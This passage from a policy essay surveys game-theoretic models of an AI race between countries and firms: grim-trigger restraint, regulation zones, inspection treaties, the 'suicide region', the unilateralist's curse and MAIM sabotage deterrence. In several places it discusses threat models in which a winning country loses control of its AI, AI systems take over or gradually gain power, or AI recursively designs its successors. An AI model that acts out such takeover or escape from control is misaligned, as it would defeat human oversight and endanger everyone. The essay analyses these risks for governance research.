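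If the end is uncertain, each country can threaten to punish the other. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose for simplicity that the countries earn the same from their AI products at either pace while they wait for AGI, and let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. A country that cheats benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives before the other responds. But it starts a permanent race, so it will certainly bear c in the end. Restraint lasts if

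c > h(0.5 − x)(A − B).

When c is 10, h must be below 10/16, or 62.5%. The payoffs that make racing the best choice in a single decision can therefore support restraint over many rounds. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, so the countries have to start out trusting each other.

The income countries earn from AI before AGI arrives can affect whether they cooperate. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, nine rounds without it pass on average, so even a small difference in earnings per round adds up. Cooperation is easier if two careful countries earn more from their AI than two hasty ones, for instance because customers prefer reliable products, and harder if a country that speeds up alone can take the market.

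A round is best understood as the time a country needs to notice that its rival has sped up and respond. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, it has a 46% chance of arriving within a year and 71% within two. With c at 10, restraint would survive a one-year delay in detection but not a two-year one. Abraham and colleagues accordingly say that punishments work only if countries can detect cheating. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when two firms would slow down without any government rule, and also finds that restraint is harder to sustain if a firm can hide its newest systems for longer.

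### Skill, hostility and knowledge of rivals

Abraham and colleagues treat c as given. In the earlier model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the danger results from how many precautions each team chooses to take. Roussel and colleagues credit it as the first formal model of an AI race to the bottom.

Each team draws a random skill level between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with safety 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is its hostility to the rival. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

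The larger µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners. If µ is close to zero, the teams are almost equally skilled, and in the only equilibrium none of them takes any precautions. Table 7 applies the model's formulas at µ = 2, where full precautions set a team back by half the range of skill.

Table 7. Chance that the winning team causes a disaster when µ = 2

| | Teams know nobody's skill | Teams know only their own skill | Teams know everyone's skill |
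|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row where there is any risk, halving the hostility lowers it and moving from two teams to five raises it. Doubling µ to 4 would cut the risk for two fully hostile teams from 33% to 8% if they know only their own skill, and from 42% to 23% if they know each other's. But when µ is high and teams know only their own skill, adding teams reduces the risk, because a weak and desperate team becomes less likely to win.

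Risk also rises from left to right, as the teams learn more. A team that knows nothing about anyone's skill can't tell whether a shortcut would win it the race or only add risk to a race it would have won anyway. When teams know their own skill, the weak ones cut corners, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's skill is public, even a very strong leader cuts corners if the runner-up is close. The leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e at 1, a leader 0.3 points ahead has a safety level of only 0.3 and a 70% chance of causing a disaster, while a leader a full point ahead can be completely safe. This agrees with Aschenbrenner's claim that a comfortable lead is safer than a close race, but it also means that a leader who sees a rival catching up will give up safety to stay in front.

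Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a small lead improves a country's chances but does not guarantee a win. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are close to decisive. Otherwise it is safer on balance, because countries that discover a wide gap between them compete less. In their example of the dangerous case, the space race, President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and then sped it up. The example shows that a close and visible rival can speed up a race, but launching a satellite did not risk a shared disaster.

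Hostility also matters in other models. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind and only moderately hostile does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

These results pose a problem for a rule that relies on inspection, because inspectors may reveal each side's progress to the other. Tan expects verification to slow the race during development but to make the final stage, when one side might break out, less stable. Inspectors could reduce this problem by reporting only whether a country is complying, not how advanced its models are.

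### When regulation helps and when it only delays benefits

A rule that slows everyone down has a drawback if the technology is useful and the danger is small. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) examined when regulation is worthwhile. They used evolutionary game theory, which follows a population whose members tend to copy whoever is doing better. In their model, 100 developers compete in pairs for a large prize. A developer that ignores safety works s times as fast as a safe one but risks a disaster that wipes out its gains. Some developers start out safe and then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

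If the prize is near, speed is almost all that matters. Two developers split the prize whether both are safe or both are unsafe. Unsafe developers reach it s times as fast but may lose it in a disaster. Both are better off safe if the chance of disaster is above 1 − 1/s, but safe behaviour spreads through the population only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3s). When s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Table 8 shows the payoffs per round for a prize of 10,000 that takes safe developers 100 rounds to reach. It leaves out the much smaller income earned along the way.

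Table 8. Payoffs per round in a short race when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast

| Chance of disaster | Both safe (R) | Unsafe alone (T) | Both unsafe (P) | Safe alone (S) | Game | Behaviour that spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 60 | 0 | Deadlock | Unsafe |
| 50% | 50 | 75 | 37.5 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma | Unsafe |
| 70% | 50 | 45 | 22.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Unsafe |
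| 90% | 50 | 15 | 7.5 | 0 | Stag hunt | Safe |

In Han and colleagues' model, regulation helps when the risk of disaster from unsafe development is between 33% and 78%. In this "dilemma zone", all developers would be better off if they all worked safely, but they end up cutting corners. At a 20% risk, in the "innovation zone", both developers prefer to race, and a rule would only delay the benefits. At 90%, in the "compliance zone", developers choose safety without a rule.

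The dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma below 67% and a stag hunt above it. In the stag hunt, unsafe behaviour spreads because developers don't know whom they will face. At 70%, a developer that is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival can expect a payoff of 25 from being safe and about 34 from being unsafe. An enforced rule can therefore be useful even if nobody wants to cheat on a safe rival, because it assures each developer that the others will be safe too.

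If the prize is very far off, developers care more about their income in each round, and safe behaviour usually spreads. Han and colleagues found that some populations then become too cautious. When the chance of disaster is low, everyone would gain from more risk-taking, and strict monitoring makes things worse. With more than two competitors, the dilemma zone grows in both kinds of race, and in short races the compliance zone disappears.

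The percentages are a poor guide to how much risk a government should accept. In this model, a developer can lose no more than it would have won, and welfare is defined as the developers' average payoff. A 20% chance of disaster falls in the innovation zone only because the loss is no bigger than the prize. If the disaster killed people outside the race, a rule would be worth having at a much lower risk.

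The results also depend on who competes with whom. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) ran the same game on networks in which a few developers have many rivals and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, which reduced the need for regulation. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few participants. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of such models, objects that most of them assume a winner-takes-all race, although shared safety tests or an agreement to share extraordinary profits could make AI development more cooperative.

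### Who would enforce the rule

A government can inspect and fine the companies in its country, but there is no world government to do the same to countries. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists further obstacles to an international rule on AI. Developers can easily copy and modify software, and they can train models in secret. People may not know which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them. A country can also gain more by cheating the more the others hold back. If an agreement needs a world authority to enforce it, countries cannot escape the prisoner's dilemma between them.

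The reply is that countries can agree on inspections and penalties themselves, and that the penalty can be the other side restarting its own programme. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, 1.0 in an open race and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other advances. Both pay for inspectors, and a country that learns of cheating in time can restart its programme. The threat to restart is credible because racing yields 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. To deter cheating, inspectors need only a 32% chance of catching it in time, because cheating then yields no more on average than the 2.5 from complying.

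That much inspection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. A government that fears a rival might cheat through misjudgment, as well as for gain, would want more inspection. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, and the example does not account for the military secrets that inspectors might learn.

Gan describes a proposal, Plan A, in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and train AI only in audited facilities. This would make secret training harder without requiring inspectors to find secret software. But the two governments would still have to agree on what to prohibit before they knew which capabilities were dangerous.

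Rewards can partly replace penalties. In *The IAEA Solution*, a country that is behind gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader, and under some conditions neither gains by breaking the deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a similar exchange under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries don't pursue nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use gains from the race to fund faster safety research until Tan's suicide region disappears.

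Even a well-designed agreement may not last. In Gan's example, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a cheat who starts later can move faster. A country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret if it started cheating when the pause began, but only 8.6 months if it started a year later and 5.7 months if it started two years later. As this time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth to either country. Halving the cost of inspection extends this limit to about 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. If computing power doubles every three months instead of every six, the limit falls to about 11 months. A treaty that also restricted new chips could therefore last longer than one that restricted only their use.

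## The case that racing is against each actor's own interest

An agreement needs penalties if each side would gain by racing while the other held back. Several writers on AI think neither side would gain, because superintelligence is so dangerous to whoever builds it that even a selfish government should prefer a world in which nobody does. If they are right, the payoff from mutual restraint (R) is higher than the payoff from racing alone (T), and the race is a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

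### Racing and having a reason to race

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has argued along these lines since 2022. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) considered someone who fears that a machine will seize control of the world. That person can try to build a safer machine first or try to stop people from building such machines at all. Grace thought the second option deserved at least some consideration. According to a summary of the essay, which also contains a game model, the best strategy for avoiding catastrophe is quite sensitive to the model's parameters, and many reasonable values favour not racing.

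Grace argued in the Time article *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (2023) that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, whereas one side can win an ordinary arms race by pulling ahead. Grace was responding to the common objection that if a careful laboratory pauses, a reckless one will decide everyone's future.

Grace's *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026) distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Chess champions may be playing chess as hard as they can, but if all the prizes are for checkers, they are not in a chess tournament. Grace compares AI developers to cities, each hurrying to pull a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies get one. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers, so the fact that other cities are pulling them in is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest one.

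Whether racing serves an actor's own interest matters because people use the race to justify imposing large risks on others and not trying to persuade rivals to slow down. Both justifications require that going fast is in the actor's interest. The comparison with Troy doesn't disprove this, since the horse might contain treasure. Disproving it requires some estimate of what winning would bring.

### The dangers of winning

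In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two main assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. They argue that if both assumptions are true, a race is extremely dangerous even for the country that wins it.

One danger is war. A country that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the leader to avoid this:

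- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing to build it.
- It might hide its progress, but data centres, energy use and supply chains are hard to hide.
- Its rivals might think they could still win, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the comfortable, well-protected lead he wants would also give China the strongest reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a government would actually do so. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

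The winner might also lose control of its AI. For a lead to be decisive, AI has to improve too quickly for rivals to catch up, which also leaves researchers the least time to find new ways of controlling it. An AI that could defeat every other country's army could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman argue that assuming a lead would be decisive makes winning more attractive, but also makes losing control more likely and more harmful. They take no position on how likely it is overall.

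Finally, the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower everyone else in their own country, for instance in a coup. A democracy that raced to protect itself from dictatorship might therefore become a dictatorship. This is a strong argument that racing is against the national interest, but it may be less persuasive to the people deciding whether to race, who might expect to control the superintelligence themselves.

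Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, a country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Holding back is then the better choice if the rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same, so even unreliable inspections could provide enough assurance. But that threshold is low because of the large difference between 10 and 2. If racing alone were worth 9, the rival would have to be more than 50% likely to hold back.

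### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind and revise them in three steps. They warn that only the order of the payoff numbers matters.

Table 9. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's payoffs to each country

| | Both restrained (R) | Racing alone (T) | Both racing (P) | Restrained alone (S) | Game |
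|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| With doubts about the winner's advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | R and T tie |
| With the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The first revision counts all five dangers together: preventive war, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, deliberate misuse of obedient AI, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems as competitors increasingly rely on them. Teaching AI to do what its owners intend would remove only one of these. The dangers also rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is little reason to doubt the others. If each had an independent 3% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be about 14%.

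Racing makes these dangers harder to deal with. Laws and treaties take time, and faster AI research does little to speed them up. Safety tests are of little use if a developer won't stop when they find a problem, for fear of falling behind. And if AI advances twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

The second revision is that a one-step lead in AI may never give a country the prize of control over its rivals. The country might need a fifteen-step lead, which its rivals could prevent by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. An AI that rapidly improves itself might create that lead, but such an AI would also be harder to control.

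The third revision raises the payoff for mutual restraint (R) from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could share safety research and would be less likely to go to war. The conclusion depends on this step. Without it, R equals the payoff for racing alone (T), so the slightest doubt about the rival would make a country race. Aschenbrenner would object that the step assumes cooperation he considers fanciful. But the first revision could go further. It lowers only the payoff for mutual racing, although a country that raced alone could also lose control of its AI. If that risk lowered T below 3, the game would be a stag hunt without any extra benefit from cooperation.

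### How likely a disaster has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, calculates how large the danger must be to change the game. It replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that AI is nothing like nuclear weapons. A country can build bombs and keep them for retaliation, but Ash says that building AI and "firing" it are the same act, and that a country that held back cannot respond once its rival switches on a working superintelligence. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is "well north of 50%".

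In the post's model, nothing changes if neither side builds, so R is 0. The side that builds first gains W if it keeps control of its AI, and the other side loses W. With probability p, the builder loses control and both sides lose D. If both race, each has an even chance of being first. The payoffs are then

R = 0 (both restrained)

T = (1 − p)W − pD (racing alone)

P = −pD (both racing)

S = −(1 − p)W − pD (restrained alone).

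P contains no W because each side is as likely to win as to lose. P is greater than S by (1 − p)W, so a side whose rival races should race too unless disaster is certain. But racing alone is better than mutual restraint only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means

p < W/(W + D).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the chance of disaster is below this threshold and a stag hunt if it is above. Ash's figure of 50% is right if a disaster is only as bad as winning is good. The threshold falls to 10% if a disaster is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, 9 is a fairly conservative ratio, because a disaster would mean a complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction. The post cites Amodei and Musk, who have both put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. Altman has said it is not zero, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind,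 has said it is probably not negligible.

The harm of losing to a rival does not affect the threshold. An actor suffers that harm only if the rival builds, and the threshold compares two cases in which the rival does not. So fear of a Chinese victory, however great, cannot by itself turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. But if the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and p is very low, both sides may prefer a race to mutual restraint, a situation called deadlock.

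### How much trust restraint needs

A stag hunt still ends in a race if the players distrust each other. In this model, restraint is the better choice only if the chance that the rival is restrained exceeds

(1 − p)W/(pD).

Table 10. Payoffs and the trust that restraint needs when W = 1 and D = 9

| Chance of disaster (p) | Racing alone (T) | Both racing (P) | Restrained alone (S) | Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraint is above |
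|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Never |
| 12% | −0.20 | −1.08 | −1.96 | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | −1.80 | −2.60 | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | −4.50 | −5.00 | 11% |

Just above the threshold, then, the stag hunt gives little reason to expect restraint. At a 12% danger, both sides would prefer that nobody build the AI, but a one-in-five chance that the other will build is enough to make each side race. Restraint can survive serious doubt about the other side only when the danger is much larger.

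The worse losing would be for Ash, the more likely the rival's restraint must be before Ash does better by holding back. With p at 20%, if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the rival's chance of restraint must be above 62% instead of 44%. If losing is as bad as the disaster itself, it must be above 80%.

These figures assume that an actor's choice does not influence its rival's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this influence is considerable. A country that races makes its rival more likely to conclude that it must race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race, because they consider that case unrealistic. Suppose that p is 20%, and that the rival has a 40% chance of holding back if the country does but only a 10% chance if it races. Restraint then yields −1.56 on average and racing −1.72, so restraint is better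 even though 40% is below the 44% in the table.

### When a second racer adds danger

In the post's basic model, as in the RAND model, a disaster is just as likely with one racer as with two. But a second racer may make the first hurry, and two projects can go wrong in more ways than one project can.

Suppose one racer brings a 5% chance of disaster and two bring 20%, with W still at 1 and D at 9. Racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, which is better than mutual restraint. Staying out while the rival races is worth −0.95 − 0.45 = −1.4, and joining is worth −0.2 × 9 = −1.8. An actor should therefore stay out if its rival is certain to race, and the game is chicken. With these payoffs, joining is a mistake whenever the second racer would raise the chance of disaster above about 15.6%.

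If the two projects fail independently and either failure would be a disaster, the change is larger. Two racers that each carry a 12% risk create a combined risk of about 23%. Once p exceeds W/D, or about 11% in this example, an actor does better to stay out whatever its rival does, so the game is harmony. It is a stag hunt only between 10% and 11%. In a reply to a reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, its author agrees that harmony becomes possible over a wide range if the loser's AI can also cause a disaster.

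The post assumes that a second superintelligence can't add a separate danger, because the first would defeat or prevent any later one. Advocates of racing expect this kind of dominance. If they are right, the second racer adds danger only by making both sides less careful. Otherwise, the second project is an extra danger and winning is worth less.

### The suicide region

Tan, whose model concerns a race that has already begun, gives the main reason to doubt that danger will stop anyone. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the leader pays a cost I to launch AGI. With probability π, the AI is safe and the leader gets a prize V, while the follower gets nothing. Otherwise both lose D. The payoffs are

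Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D.

Launching first is better than following if the prize, V, exceeds I/π, regardless of the harm from a disaster, D. But the expected payoff from launching is positive only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. In the suicide region between these two values, players race to launch even though they should expect a loss. If π is 80%, I is 10 and D is 200, the region runs from 12.5 to 62.5. With a prize of 50, the leader can expect to lose 10 and the follower 40, so each player tries to launch first. A worse disaster widens the region, because doubling D raises the top to 112.5 and leaves the bottom at 12.5.

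For the same reason, Tan doubts that a serious but survivable AI accident would stop the race. Such an accident might convince both players that D is larger than they thought without making either more willing to come second.

The follower's payoff in Tan's game, however, assumes that the other player launches, so the players are not choosing between racing and a world without AGI. If neither launched, each would get 0, which is better than the leader's −10, so a player who was sure that the other would wait should wait too. The suicide region describes well how a stag hunt goes wrong when each side assumes the other will race, and the conclusion that danger does not deter racing holds only under that assumption.

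Tan does not think voluntary pauses would work, and proposes changing the payoffs instead. The leader could post a deposit and forfeit it if it launched an AI without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice D to make players wait as long as is best for both together. Tan concedes that nobody could afford this if D is the cost of global ruin, but smaller deposits would still help. The winner could also share the prize. In the example above, players would wait long enough if the follower received about 44% of it. Both remedies need an enforcer, so a race at this stage may need the penalties that a stag hunt was supposed to make unnecessary.

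### The least worried actor decides

Real actors also disagree about p. If any one of them can start the race, whoever thinks the danger is smallest is likely to start it, even if most of them correctly judge that it is a bad idea. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose a disaster is 9 times as bad as winning is good, so racing is worthwhile only if the risk of disaster is below 10%, and suppose the true risk is 15%. Each actor has a 20% chance of wrongly putting the risk below 10%, independently of the others. With two actors, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 36%, and with five it is 67%. If the others prefer to hold back only as long as everyone else does, as in a stag hunt, one actor's mistake gives them good reason to race too, and can start a race that almost nobody wanted. An optimist who knows that every other expert is more worried should suspect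 a mistake, but may never learn this if competitors keep their research secret.

The curse is worse if each actor believes that it is safer than the others. In Tan's model, this belief increases the benefit of going first by D times the supposed difference in safety. If D is 200 and a developer thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's 70%, this "saviour premium" is 20. That is more than the launch cost of 10, so the developer would want to launch first even if the prize were worthless. The premium grows with D, so the developers most afraid of a disaster have the strongest reason to hurry. A serious accident might make them race harder, because each would be more convinced that it must beat the others.

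Some leaders may value winning more than the examples have assumed. A leader for whom winning is four times as good as a disaster is bad should race alone at any risk of disaster below 80%. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* objected that the winner might get to shape the whole future by its own values, which could outweigh the harm of a disaster. Someone in power might also hope that superintelligence will arrive in time to save them from old age. The author doubts that officials consider living longer in these decisions, but concedes that the heads of AI companies might.

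Even a government that cares only about survival may build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop it and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States waits, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, and the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction. It therefore goes ahead, although it would prefer an agreement that reliably stopped both countries from building.

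The example depends on treating dominance and extinction as equally bad. Suppose instead that dominance is a tenth as bad, and that China would also have a 10% chance of losing control. Waiting is then as bad as a 3.8% chance of extinction, so the United States should wait. The American physicist Arthur Compton made a similar comparison when discussing whether the first atomic test might burn up the atmosphere. He said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

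### When one side is ahead

Roussel and colleagues examine whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a country's own interest. Unlike the cases so far, theirs allows one rival to be ahead. They assume that a country that races has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. They also assume that a country that holds back develops more slowly but may still win, and that its AI is safe if it does. C is the harm from losing control of AI, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Table 11 applies their formulas to a contest in which the winner takes everything and small leads matter a good deal. With a gap of 0.2, the leader wins 88% of the time if both countries race or both hold back.

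Table 11. Stable outcomes in the moratorium model

| Cost of losing control (C) | Equal rivals | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both hold back | Leader holds back, follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both hold back | Both hold back |
| 10 | Both hold back | Both hold back |

Between equals, mutual restraint becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, but until C reaches about 8.9, each side will hold back only if it trusts the other to do the same. Above 8.9, each should hold back even if the other races, because one side's restraint makes everyone safer. The chance of disaster is 15% if both race, but about 12% if only one does, because that side wins only about 82% of the time.

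With a gap of 0.2, the leader would still win 62% of the time if it held back while the follower raced, so it holds back once C passes about 1.4. The follower has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners, and it keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader holds back while the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If C is 2, for example, no amount of trust will make the follower stop. But if C is 5, the lead helps, because the leader holds back whatever the follower does, and the follower then does best to hold back too. Without a lead, two rivals with the same fear of disaster could still end up racing.

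This partly supports the case for getting ahead. A lead allows restraint, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but whether the follower also holds back depends on how much it fears a disaster, and a larger lead does not remove that dependence. A smaller prize makes restraint easier in both cases. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, equal rivals can sustain mutual restraint when C is above about 0.8, and each should hold back whatever the other does when C is above about 5.9.

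Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as larger. They cite experts' warnings in 2023, the declaration 28 countries signed at the first global AI safety summit that November, and the network of government AI safety institutes that followed. They concede that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now. Their evidence shows that officials take the danger more seriously than before, but the outcome depends on how officials weigh that danger against losing. Bessent's statement in 2026 that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead places the United States near the top row of the table.

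## The case for holding rivals back by threat

A country that fears a rival's AI can threaten to wreck the rival's project, rather than only trusting the rival or trying to outrun it. If the threat is believable, even a government that cares little about treaties or accidents may decide that the capability isn't worth trying to build. Deterrence of this kind needs no world authority, because each side enforces the limit itself.

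### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes the best-known version of this case. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They named their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, a state that makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

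The threatened response escalates in steps, from covert interference to open attacks on AI facilities, and could end in hostilities unrelated to AI. The early steps give the other side a chance to back down.

The main trigger for intervention is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research on their own and design their successors. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, distinguish this from the AI-assisted research that companies already do. They think a recursion could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one and is also a plausible way to lose control of AI. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene whether it expects the project to succeed or to fail.

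Hendrycks and Khoja hope this standoff will hold for some years, until states can move to something easier to verify. Meanwhile, they want governments to discuss their red lines, accept inspections and avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals can no longer threaten them. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, leaving each exposed to the other's retaliation.

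### How the threat changes the comparison

A threat of sabotage makes racing alone (T) less attractive, because the racer may lose its project. It also raises the payoff for holding back alone (S), because a country that builds nothing may still be able to stop its rival from getting the capability.

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues can show how effective sabotage would have to be. In the earlier example with c at 10, a restrained country might try to sabotage a rival that races alone. If it succeeds, both return to the slower pace. The restrained country then gets the mutual-restraint payoff of 60, and the racer gets 60 minus the 10 it wasted on its investment.

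Table 12. The RAND example with a threat of sabotage (R = 60, P = 50)

| Chance that sabotage works | Racing alone (T) | Restrained alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66 | 34 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | 61.2 | 41.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 58 | 47 | Stag hunt |
| 70% | 54.8 | 52.2 | Harmony |

The game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of success passes about 38%. Above about 62%, each country should hold back whatever the other does.

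These results depend on the wasted investment. Without it, a country whose project fails is no worse off than if it had never tried, so racing alone is never worse than mutual restraint. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, raised a similar objection in March 2025, arguing that a country that gives up its project to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well take the chance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats are useful even against a rival that keeps racing, because they could steer it away from the riskiest methods and force it to spend money on protection. They add that if the rival refused all inspection, the others would learn something about its intentions.

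The table also assumes that sabotage does the attacker no harm. If the risk of retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by 5, sabotage has to work 81% of the time, instead of 62%, before holding back is better than joining the race.

### A game in which both sides sabotage

MAIM treats sabotage as a punishment that states hold in reserve. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root 2026), reaches a less hopeful result. It starts with a single decision by the United States and China. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated and gave up sabotage, but the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and its equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

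Root then finds that repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and the "wonder weapons" an AGI breakthrough might produce each make the situation less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition could support restraint. A long rivalry gives each side time to punish cheating, but also more opportunities to do damage.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last version, which adds shared risks that build up, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous AI. This agrees with the earlier finding that a large enough shared harm turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

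*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that in role-playing exercises, players representing the United States and China commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both sides down, but neither stopped. The sample is small, but the outcome is closer to Root's mutual sabotage than to MAIM, in which the fear of sabotage is supposed to prevent the attempt.

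### What nuclear deterrence had that AI lacks

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective and argue that AI clearly or possibly fails to meet each one. The most important are that each side can see an attack coming, knows what counts as an attack, and can still respond after one.

Large data centres are easy to see, but it is much harder to tell what the AI inside them can do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that better algorithms can matter as much as more chips. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American officials said they were surprised, partly because DeepSeek had needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. American analysts could also make the opposite mistake, seeing China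 stockpile chips for an ordinary national cloud service and concluding that it was racing to superintelligence.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state can't threaten to punish violations that it needs the inspections to detect. The state might instead have to threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, which MIRI says would be a form of blackmail that states have reason to resist.

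The red line is also less clear than in the nuclear case. A missile launch is a distinct event, but AI research can become autonomous gradually, in steps too small to justify an attack. In September 2026, Amodei reported that AI was helping to build its successors, which suggests that companies are already partway there. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation by themselves would be unmistakable, and that most projections allow months or years between that point and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid.

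However, Wildeford and Delaney use almost the same example against MAIM. They cite the 2018 American nuclear policy, which allowed a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centres. The example shows that vague threats can work, but it helps the country that is ahead in AI more than the one trying to hold it back.

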